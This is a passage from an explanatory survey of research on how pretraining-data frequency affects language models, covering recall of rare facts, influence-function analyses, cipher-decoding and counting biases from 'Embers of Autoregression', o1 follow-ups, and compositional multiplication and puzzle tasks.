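Famous people appear in more documents of every kind, so fame alone could have produced the trend. To check, Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mentioned only the subject of the question, or only the answer. Each count predicted accuracy across the whole set of questions. But neither predicted it among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, so accuracy apparently depends on how often the two appear together.

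Questions about rare facts are not harder to understand, but they could still be harder to answer from memory for some reason other than rarity. Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the Natural Questions items with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed roughly the same pattern when the prompt included a paragraph containing the answer. Both the people and the models had the answer in front of them, so these results don't show how hard the questions are to answer from memory.

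Kandpal and colleagues tested the cause more directly by retraining a model. They first trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of English web pages. They then took 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of counts (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on) and deleted every document relevant to any of them, which removed about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on what was left, did significantly worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that had few, because even the first model had rarely got those right.

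The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline would lower those scores too. A third model trained on C4 minus a random 30% would have been a better control, like the random deletions in Misra and Mahowald's grammar experiment. The missing documents still probably caused most of the drop, since the overall decline was slight. The experiment compares many documents with none, so it doesn't show how much each additional document helps.

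Larger models answered more questions about rare facts correctly. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of its size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. An extrapolation that long is a poor guide to models trained in other ways, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes continuing failures on rare and specialised knowledge, even though larger models are better on average. Retrieving relevant text is a more practical remedy than increasing model size. When Kandpal and colleagues added three paragraphs from a Wikipedia search to the prompt, accuracy improved at every level of frequency, especially on rare facts.

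### Stored answers and learned procedures

A model can't reliably say where Dante was born unless its training text included that fact, so depending on that text for factual questions doesn't show that the model lacks an ability. The same dependence matters more in arithmetic, because a general method would work for any number. It is therefore important to find out whether models depend on their training text in the same way for both.

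Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared four tasks using Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. They matched phrases in each question with related phrases in its answer and counted how often each pair appeared in the same document. They used the counts to calculate how probable each answer phrase was, then checked whether Pythia's probabilities ranked the phrases in a similar order. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

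On TriviaQA, the correlation peaked above 0.35 and grew with model size. On the factual parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it exceeded 0.25 but shrank as models grew. Translation and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, showed no significant correlation. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for facts and more on generalisation for translation and maths.

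That seems reasonable for translation, because larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs that appear nowhere in the Pile. The maths result is much weaker evidence. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, and we can't learn much about how a successful model works from one that nearly always fails.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by choosing types of maths problem that their models got right at least 80% of the time. They tested two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and gave each 40 factual questions and 40 maths problems. The maths problems involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or simple equations. The researchers then estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer.

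An influence estimate is an approximate answer to the question of how much more probable a model's answer would have been if a particular document had counted slightly more in training. The direct method would be to remove the document, train the model again and compare, but nobody can do that for millions of documents. Instead, researchers work from the finished model. Training on a document pushes the parameters in some direction, and there is also a direction that would make the answer more probable. If the two roughly agree, the document has a positive influence on the answer. In symbols:

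influence ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the push from the document and g is the direction that most quickly raises the logarithm of the answer's probability. H describes how sharply the training error curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less weight to directions in which a small change would greatly increase the error. H is far too large to compute for a model with billions of parameters, so Ruis and colleagues approximated it. As a check, they removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

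For each question, the researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the model's answer and searched the top 500 for the correct answer. With the smaller model, it appeared in those 500 for 55% of factual questions and 7.4% of maths problems. With the larger model, it appeared for 30% of factual questions and no maths problems. Documents that strongly influenced the answer to one slope problem also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers, whereas for most factual questions the influential documents were different each time. Many of the influential documents for slope problems gave the method as a formula or as computer code. At least one such document was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

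The 5 million documents are only a sample of the training text, so an answer could be missing from the influential documents because it isn't in the sample. This objection is weakest for the arithmetic results. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample and found worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems in documents outside the top 500. Those documents were available, but the model seems not to have relied on them. For slopes and equations, the researchers found only three such steps, so the lack of answers among the influential documents is much less informative.

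These findings are compatible with the frequency effects in GPT-J. A model can learn a method from worked examples and still apply it more reliably to numbers that are common in its training text. Ruis and colleagues say they don't claim that reasoning is free of such effects. Their evidence counts against the idea that the Cohere models simply looked up answers to easy maths problems.

### How the preference for common items changes during training

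The models in these studies had finished pretraining. Researchers can also test copies saved earlier in pretraining to see when a preference for common items appears and whether it goes away.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models' predictions with word counts, using more than 1,400 copies saved during the training of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, a model's predictions mostly match how common each word is. Later they match how often each word follows the previous word, and then the previous two, three and four words.

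Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the models' probabilities from word frequency, the frequency of five-word sequences, and how similar a word's meaning is to its context. These three measures explained up to 98% of the variation at the early peak and at least half later on. The fit fell furthest for the largest models, which presumably had learned more complex patterns. Even a perfect predictor would partly follow these measures, because common words and sequences really are more likely to come next. A better sign of bias is that the models continued to give common words more probability than the five-word sequences alone would predict.

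In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found similar stages in models' answers to questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" France appears about three times as often as Brazil in their corpus, so a model that chose the more frequent name would get this question wrong. They trained small models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus artificial sentences stating correct comparisons.

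When the artificial sentences made up 0.1% of the text, the model at first tended to choose the more common name. Later it favoured a position, either the first or the last name in the question, and finally it chose the larger country. With 0.01% or less, it never learned to compare sizes. With 1%, it skipped the stage of choosing by position.

Chan and colleagues also selected training text so that all countries were mentioned about equally often. The early preference for common names was then much weaker, and the model learned to compare sizes sooner. This is stronger evidence that frequency affects what the model learns than a correlation in a finished model, although selecting text by country also changes the topics it covers.

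OLMo-2, a family of open models trained without the artificial sentences, went through the stages in largely the same order. In the earliest available copy of the 32-billion-parameter version, name frequency was the best predictor of the model's answer in 15 of 18 kinds of question. These included eight of the nine kinds that ask for the smaller value, where the more common name is usually wrong. On questions about the area of countries, the 1-billion and 7-billion versions never progressed beyond choosing by position, while the 13-billion and 32-billion versions learned to compare the areas.

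Even late in training, Chan and colleagues' small model was more accurate when the right answer was the more common name. A finished model can therefore show a frequency effect either because it never learned the task or because it learned the task but kept some of its earlier preference for common names. Items where the rarer name is correct help to distinguish these cases, because a model that only follows frequency should score far below chance on them, while a model that has learned the task and has only a mild preference should score above chance.

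### What the counts leave out

Word frequency is related to so many other properties of words that researchers can easily mistake it for something else. For example, studies of metaphor use surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is in its context, according to a model. Surprisal from smaller models matches people's ratings of how novel a metaphor is better than surprisal from larger models does, which might suggest that smaller models predict words more like people do.

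Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared word frequency and model surprisal with novelty ratings for 15,155 metaphors. Word frequency had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.66 with the ratings. Surprisal from the smallest Pythia model came closest, at 0.62, after 128 training steps. At that point, its surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with word frequency. With further training, the correlation between its surprisal and the ratings fell to 0.45. The apparent advantage of small and barely trained models may come largely from word frequency.

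Vocabulary can also affect scores across a whole test. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models from scratch on four corpora and compared the word frequencies in each corpus with those in ten tests. On every test, models did better when their corpus matched the test's word frequencies more closely. They then selected the 20% of documents in one corpus that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests. In one comparison, a model trained on these documents scored 4.1 percentage points higher on those tests than a model trained on a random selection. Contamination explains little of this gain, because 3.4 points remained after they removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with the tests.

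Documents with the same vocabulary as a science test are often about science, so the model's scores may reflect knowledge of the subject rather than exposure to the words themselves. Word frequencies also did not predict which corpus would produce the best scores on tests of grammar and maths.

In some tests, researchers have found no link between accuracy and frequency. Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025), in *WUGNECTIVES*, used invented names so that models couldn't rely on facts about them. A reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables from "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", and also from "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes". The 17 models they tested did little better than guessing on sentences with "although" and similar words, even though these words are common. No model showed a significant correlation between its accuracy on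 a linking word and how often that word appears in Dolma, a large open corpus.

This is a narrow result. Only the linking words were counted, since invented names have no meaningful frequency, and different uses of a word such as "since" were counted together. With only 41 linking words, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 wouldn't have been significant. But the result shows that a word can be very common without models learning to draw the right inferences from it. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented names with real ones, scores rose and larger models generally did better, whereas size had made no clear difference with invented names. A test that used only real names could have made larger models seem better at interpreting the linking words, when they may just have known more about the things named, such as vegetables and islands.

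The counts contain errors. For each of 300 questions, Kandpal and colleagues checked one document that had been counted as relevant. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something useful, and 40% were irrelevant. Counts also miss documents that express the fact in an unexpected way. Ruis and colleagues often found the answers to English questions in influential documents in other languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. If these errors are random, they make the measured link between counts and accuracy weaker than the real one. Arithmetic has a more basic problem, because a count of "24" includes page numbers and phrases like "24 hours", so it doesn't measure how many multiplications the model saw.

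Companies keep the training text of most leading models private, so outsiders can't count what is in it. For OpenAI's GPT-3, Kandpal and colleagues estimated the counts from a smaller public corpus. They found the same trend as in open models, but put the results in an appendix because of the uncertainty. Such estimates are probably reasonable for trivia, because when they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Public text is likely to be a worse guide to arithmetic in current reasoning models, which are also trained on large numbers of problems after pretraining.

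## Ciphers, word reversal and counting: when common answers are easier

Outsiders know that most of a language model's training consisted of predicting the next token of ordinary writing, even when the company keeps the training text private. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted the errors this training should produce, then tested for them. Autoregression means generating text one token at a time, and "embers" is a reply to researchers who had reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues expected models to do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when people often write about the task. They expected this even for tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant because only one answer is right.

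The main example is rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "stay" becomes "fgnl". People use it online to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Each coded sentence has exactly one decoding, and someone who knows the method can apply it to any sentence.

### How a likely answer can beat the right one

The argument rests on Bayes' rule. A model decoding a message should produce the output that is most probable given the input. According to Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

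P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term, called the likelihood, is how probable the coded message would be if this output were the right decoding. The second, called the prior, is how probable the output is as a piece of text, ignoring the message. For a cipher, the likelihood is 1 for the right decoding and 0 for every other, so the prior shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some wrong decodings a likelihood slightly above 0, so it can output a wrong decoding that is a much more common piece of text than the right one.

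GPT-4 made an error of this kind on a message that decodes to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons". It wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 the two words are "punatrq" and "punagrq", which differ in one letter. Here is how that could happen, with invented numbers:

| Word | Prior | Likelihood, cipher known perfectly | Product | Likelihood, cipher known imperfectly | Product |
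|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chanted (right) | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 0.0000098 |
| changed (wrong) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

"Chanted" wins with perfect knowledge of the cipher, even though it is a thousand times less probable in that sentence. When knowledge of the cipher is imperfect, "changed" wins by about five to one, although the coded letters still fit "chanted" almost 200 times better. "Changed" would win with any likelihood above about 0.001. If the original word had been "changed", the imperfect knowledge would have done no harm, because the sentence and the coded letters would both have favoured the right word.

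We would therefore expect models to make more errors on rare tasks, because they have seen fewer examples and learned those tasks less precisely. Unusual inputs should cause errors less often than unusual answers, because a model can usually apply what it has learned to new inputs. When a model has learned almost nothing about a cipher, every decoding has about the same likelihood, so the output depends almost entirely on the prior and should be a well-known piece of text that has little to do with the message.

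McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a model has to solve. They don't claim that the model computes these two terms, and it could show the same biases without doing so. The biases also aren't specific to next-word prediction, since any system that models the probabilities of text would probably favour likely sentences, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better on common tasks.

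### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in their 2023 preprint. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Anthropic's Claude 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini 1.0. The eleven tasks include decoding ciphers, reversing the order of words, counting, sorting and multiplying. Most conditions had 100 items. The prompt described the task and gave one worked example where the description might be ambiguous.

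For the tasks that use sentences, the researchers needed answers that differed in probability but not in length. They took 100 sentences from an online news service, choosing ones in which GPT-2 gave no word a very low probability. They made a less probable set by using RoBERTa to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, and an even less probable set by shuffling the words of those new sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2 to check that the three sets differed in probability as intended.

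Models read tokens rather than letters, so they could fail at a cipher because they don't know how words are spelled. To test this, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are each a single token. Both got more than 99% right, so not knowing the spelling can't explain many of their errors.

These are GPT-4's scores when the right answer was likely and when it was unlikely:

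| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |

A sentence with one wrong letter counts as wrong, so some of these gaps look larger than they are word by word. If a sentence has ten words and errors are independent, a score of 51% means about 93% of the words are right, and a score of 13% means about 82% are right. GPT-4's rot-13 errors were mostly small. In one case, it turned "independent" into "impending" and "Indonesia" into "Indianapolis".

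Across the five models and these five tasks, answer probability had a statistically significant effect in all but two cases. Claude 3 showed no clear effect when joining letters, and Gemini 1.0 got every cipher wrong. The article-swapping result is slightly less certain because the input and the answer contain the same words in nearly the same order, so when one is probable, the other is too. Further experiments suggested that the answer's probability mattered more than the input's.

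Shuffled sentences are strange in many ways besides being improbable, so better evidence comes from a more precise experiment, in which the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one and encoded the result. The "chanted" example came from this set. If models favour likely text, they should restore the original word when they decode these messages. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one, which was the correct answer. GPT-4 changed "of their owl" to "of their own", and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". Rot-13 turns "t" into "g", so GPT-4 could also have got "changed" by copying one letter of the message unchanged, but that doesn't explain "own" or "big". A person transcribing a message might make the same corrections, often helpfully, since an odd word in ordinary writing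 is usually a typing error.

The models were also better at counting when the answer was a common number. The researchers asked each model to count the words in 30 lists of each length from 1 to 100. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of 10, which are the most common numbers in text. GPT-4's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the right number appears in the C4 corpus and 0.70 with the number's size. Frequency was also the better predictor for every other model except Llama 3. Since large numbers tend to be rarer, the researchers also compared numbers that are much more common than their neighbours with the two numbers on either side, which kept the average size the same. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better on the common numbers.

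GPT-4's higher accuracy on lists of 30 items doesn't mean that it counts them better. Given a string of 30 letters it answered 30, but it gave the same answer for a string of 29. A program that answered 30 for any list of 28 to 32 items would score 100% on lists of 30 and 0% on the other four lengths, although its estimates would be equally crude throughout. Models do better on common answers partly because they are biased towards giving them. Someone who tested GPT-4 only on lists of 10, 20 and 30 items would greatly overestimate its ability to count.

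### Unlikely inputs

As predicted, the probability of the input usually mattered much less. When GPT-4 encoded English in rot-13, it got 21% of ordinary sentences right and 11% of shuffled ones. Input probability had no significant effect on its scores for reversing words, writing Pig Latin or joining letters. In counting, the effects were mostly tiny and inconsistent in direction. GPT-4 was slightly better with common words than with rare ones, but slightly worse with letters than with emojis.

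The exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which can be recalled but not worked out. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most often online and 23% for those mentioned least. McCoy and colleagues suggest that whenever input probability affects accuracy, the model may be partly recalling stored answers for particular inputs. If so, GPT-4 may have memorised the rot-13 forms of some common words. GPT-J's arithmetic would be another example, since its accuracy depended on how common the numbers in the question were.

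In rot-13, encoding and decoding are the same operation, because moving 13 places forward or back in a 26-letter alphabet leads to the same letter. The rule for changing the letters therefore can't explain why GPT-4, tested on the same kind of ordinary sentence, scored 51% when English was the answer and 21% when English was the input. The gap need not all come from probability, since coded text probably splits into more tokens than English does, which would give a model more chances to make a mistake when writing it.

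### Common and rare tasks

There are 25 shift ciphers, one for each number of places a letter can move, and a general method would work for all of them. The most common shifts in C4 are 13, 3 and 1. When the answers were ordinary English sentences, GPT-4 decoded at least 50% of messages correctly with each of these three shifts and under 3% with each of the other 22. It scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% with a shift of 13 and 0% with the others.

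The result for a shift of 2 is hard to explain except by frequency, because if difficulty grew with the size of the shift, 2 would be harder than 1 but easier than 3. Rot-13 could be easier than a shift of 12 for a reason other than being common, since a model that moves 13 places in the wrong direction still gets the right letter. Frequency also doesn't explain the order of the top three shifts. Rot-13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents, since rot-13 appears mostly in forums and the other two mostly in explanations of ciphers. That is plausible, but it also means that the C4 counts are only a rough guide to how often GPT-4 saw each shift in training.

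Claude 3, like the other models, was noticeably better at a shift of 13, but it also did well on some of the rare shifts. The researchers infer that its method is more general than the other models'. A test with rot-13 alone would have missed this difference between Claude 3 and GPT-4.

On the rare shifts, GPT-4 often produced a well-known saying, as the Bayesian argument predicts for a model that can barely decode the message. It decoded one sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper as "To be or not to be". With a shift of 10, its answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the right ones, compared with 3.4 for rot-13. Some other errors came from the wording of the prompt. GPT-4 decoded a sentence that began "This decision was influenced" as "This decryption was engineered". A general preference for common text can't explain this error, because "decryption" is rarer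 than "decision", but the instructions mentioned ciphers, which presumably made related words more probable.

Pig Latin, a children's language game, allows a finer comparison. The player moves the consonants at the start of each word to the end and adds "ay", so that "frog" becomes "ogfray". Words that start with a vowel only get an ending, and people disagree about which one. In the Pile, the researchers found 68 mentions of the version that adds "way", 46 of "ay", 26 of "yay" and 8 of "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at writing these versions rose with their frequency, from 23% for the rarest to 42% for the most common, although they differ by at most one letter and only in words that begin with a vowel. When models translated Pig Latin into English, the version made a significant difference only for Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0, possibly because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than writing one.

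The researchers also invented a language called Boar Etruscan, which is Pig Latin with "uv" in place of "ay". GPT-4 wrote correct Pig Latin 39% of the time and correct Boar Etruscan 13%. In both comparisons, the rarer game also has rarer strings as its answers, so the results can't fully separate the effect of an uncommon task from that of an uncommon answer. Other pairs of tasks avoid this problem because both versions have the same answers. For example, joining the first letters of "revolve edifice scrappy panicky outlast negated drizzle" gives "respond", and so does joining the second letters of another list. GPT-4 scored 76% with first letters and 3% with second letters. Also with matched answers, it scored 44% when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and 0% when multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

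The sorting experiments give some evidence that rarity itself lowers accuracy, though the rare versions of a task may also be harder in themselves, as most people would be slower to sort words from Z to A. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of word lists correctly in the first and 32% in the second. For numbers, the corpus mentions descending order about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 scored 80% and 82%. GPT-4 therefore had trouble sorting backwards only where text seldom describes it.

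### Claims about difficulty and claims about inability

McCoy and colleagues conclude that some tasks and answers are harder than others for these models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. To show that GPT-4 can't decode a shift of 2, a researcher would have to try every promising form of elicitation. Testing shifts of 2 and 3 in the same way is enough to show that a shift of 2 is harder, so the study could mostly use plain prompts, which are the quickest and cheapest.

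The researchers predicted outright failure on only one task, the keyboard cipher, which replaces each letter with the one to its right on a standard keyboard. This is easy for a person who can look at a keyboard. A weak prompt could have caused a failure by itself, so they gave the models a worked chain of thought to follow. GPT-4 still got no sentence completely right. It scored 1% when the prompt included the keyboard layout and 12% when the prompt listed the replacement for every letter.

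A comparison also needs a task that the model gets right only some of the time. If it gets everything right, both conditions score 100%, which hides any difference in difficulty between them. This is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when the model gets everything wrong, as when Gemini 1.0 scored 0% on both likely and unlikely messages. The researchers left out two smaller models, OLMo and Llama 2, because they scored 0% on most tasks in early trials. The researchers also chose strange tasks to get scores in the middle range, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often these models fail in everyday use.

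When accuracy is close to zero, a more sensitive measure can sometimes still show a difference in difficulty. GPT-3.5 put almost no sentences into rot-13 correctly, so the researchers could not tell from its accuracy whether ordinary sentences were easier than shuffled ones. They instead counted the edits needed to correct each answer, and found 24 for ordinary sentences and 38.5 for shuffled ones.

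Such a modest claim can become hard to refute. McCoy and colleagues say that any setting that produces the predicted difference supports them, even if the difference vanishes in other settings because the model gets everything right. That is fair as long as some results would count against them, such as equal, mid-range scores on two versions of a task when one is much more common. Llama 3 came close to such a result with the two formulas, scoring slightly but not significantly better on the temperature conversion. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a chain of thought for the ciphers, its scores rose substantially, but likely answers and common shifts were still easier.

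### The o1 follow-up

Reasoning models are a harder test of the theory, because reinforcement learning rewards them for correct answers rather than for predicting text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the experiments with a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The study left out the tasks with the most items because o1 was expensive to run.

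The effect of answer probability remained. On rot-13, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The difference between common and rare tasks seemed to have disappeared, as o1 scored about the same on both versions of all five tasks. It joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. But with scores so close to 100%, there could still be a difference that the test was too easy to detect.

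The researchers therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting lists, every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. It then sorted substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For ciphers, they compared shifts of 13 and 12 on less likely sentences. o1 did better on 13 with these sentences, though it did about equally well on both shifts with likely ones. The Bayesian argument accounts for this. A likely answer can make up for imperfect knowledge of the cipher, so the rarer shift, 12, should cause trouble mainly when the answer is also unlikely.

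The researchers also measured difficulty by the number of tokens in o1's chain of thought, which OpenAI reports even though it hides the text. This number can vary even when every answer is right, and psychologists use reaction times for the same purpose. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, although its accuracy was almost identical. For sorting, Pig Latin and the formulas, it used about the same number for common and rare versions.

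A longer chain of thought can mean that the model found the task hard, but it can also mean that it used a more roundabout method or checked its work more often. A researcher would want to read o1's hidden chain of thought before concluding from token counts that it struggled. The accuracy results on the harder tasks don't have this ambiguity, and they support the same conclusion.

The source of o1's remaining bias is unclear. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias may enter as o1 writes each step, as in any text generator. They also suggest that if o1 weighs several lines of reasoning, it may prefer one that ends in a plausible sentence. Running a short computer program would avoid both problems, since code treats every sentence alike. The researchers noticed informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks.

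### Later models

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested other models on similar ciphers and reports that they still did better when the hidden text was English than when it was nonsense. The paper also gives accuracy separately for the first three letters of each answer. Across the models, accuracy generally fell from the first letter to the third. GPT-4o was equally accurate on all three only with English words and a shift of 3. According to the paper, it may have memorised the coded forms of English words for that shift. A general method learned mostly from examples of that shift might produce much the same result, but it should have worked on nonsense words too.

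*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, and appears less often in training text than the Caesar cipher. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, and the paper presents this as evidence that reasoning models generalise better to unfamiliar ciphers. But o4-mini did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, so training for reasoning can't be the only way to develop this ability. Companies have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

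Counting short lists is now too easy to be a useful test of many models. In *The Position Curse* (2026), versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5 counted lists of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. Lists this short would not reveal any preference for common numbers in the larger versions.

Tests of an older version of the same model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, show that a wrong count needn't mean that the model failed to count. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes these tests, which used short lists of common words.

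*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* reports that Qwen's accuracy fell to 5%, 25% and 0% at certain odd list lengths. Yet a simple program trained to read the count from the model's internal activity was right at least 85% of the time at every length except 12, where it was right 75% of the time. BERT's preference for common verb forms produced the same kind of mismatch between internal information and answers. A preference for common numbers could explain Qwen's errors, but so could a preference for even numbers. Qwen may also never use the information that the program could read.

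Counting accuracy can depend on what the items are as well as how many there are. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) reports that accuracy varied with the kind of thing listed, even with the same prompt and the same make-up of lists. McCoy and colleagues had found only small effects when they varied how common the counted words were, so meaning may affect counting in ways that word probability doesn't capture.

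All these studies compare tasks that were already common or rare. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tests the effect of frequency directly by adding examples of two artificial tasks, a comparison and modular addition, to the pretraining text of OLMo models at controlled rates. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, but smaller ones did not. This is much better evidence that task frequency itself matters. It also suggests why GPT-4 could handle three shifts and GPT-3.5 only one, and why a still larger model might handle more.

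None of this requires a model to be a mere store of common phrases. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked inside seven language models for the kind of structure that a general rule could work on. A model represents a sentence as a long list of numbers, called a vector. If that vector were just the sum of one vector per word, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look identical. The researchers tested whether models instead tie each item to its position, according to the formula

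representation ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for an item, such as "cats", and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject. ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a separate pattern for each pairing. Σ adds up the patterns, and multiplying by W and adding b converts the total to the model's own format.

The researchers fitted this formula to each model's vectors, replaced the vectors with the formula's output and let the model continue. The models' behaviour hardly changed. The researchers could also edit the structure. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the sentence had described a clever lawyer. The formula also worked for combinations they had left out when fitting it, such as "scientist" as a subject.

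These results are compatible with the cipher errors. A model could represent exactly which coded letter is in each position and still leave its replacement uncertain. It would then tend to produce the more common word. The most detailed analysis, of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b, covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. All four are common in training text, so models may still represent rare tasks less systematically.

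## Multiplication and logic puzzles: do models combine steps or match patterns?

A model can decode a shift cipher by handling each letter separately, but in long multiplication most steps use the results of earlier ones. Tasks with this structure are called compositional. A model that has learned a general method should be able to combine familiar steps in ways it has never seen, while one that relies on familiar combinations should fail on new ones, even if it knows every step.

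In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on three tasks that require combining several steps. The first was multiplying whole numbers of up to five digits. The second was Einstein's puzzle, where clues such as "the cat's owner lives next to the red house" determine who lives in each house and what they own. The third was choosing numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are next to each other in the list. From 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4, although 5 is the largest number.

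ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. On all three tasks, accuracy was nearly perfect on the smallest problems and close to zero on the largest. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models mostly match parts of a problem with computations from their training data and don't necessarily learn to solve such problems systematically.

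### Computation graphs

To measure how hard each problem was, Dziri and colleagues drew it as a computation graph. This is a diagram of every value that a particular method produces, with an arrow from each value to the ones calculated from it. Leaving out some minor steps, the graph for 7 × 49 has these layers:

| Layer | Step | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the digits | 7, 4, 9 |
| 1 | Multiply 7 by 9, and 7 by 4 | 63, 28 |
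| 2 | Split 63 into its last digit and the carry | 3, 6 |
| 3 | Add the carry to 28 | 34 |
| 4 | Write 34 in front of 3 | 343 |

The depth of a graph is the number of steps in its longest chain. Here it is four, because 343 depends on 34, which depends on the carry, which depends on 63, which depends on the digits. The width estimates how many values a solver has to keep track of at once. A related measure, average parallelism, is the number of values divided by the depth, here 9/4 = 2.25. The models' accuracy fell as average parallelism rose.

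Depth and width depend on the solving method as well as the problem. The graphs for Einstein's puzzle, for instance, assume a solver that always fills in whichever cell needs the fewest clues. A model that used a different method would have a different graph, so these measures are only rough guides to how hard a problem is for a model.

### Training GPT-3 to multiply

The models might have failed because ordinary text contains few worked multiplications. Dziri and colleagues therefore fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions with their answers, and trained separate copies on 142,000 list problems and 41,000 puzzles. The multiplication questions covered every combination of sizes in which neither number had more than four digits and the product of the two digit counts was at most nine. This includes three digits by three but not four by three.

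GPT-3 was nearly perfect on new pairs of numbers of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply beyond those sizes. The researchers then trained it on questions with every step written out, a kind of chain of thought they call a scratchpad. It was again nearly perfect within the trained range but failed completely on wider or deeper graphs.

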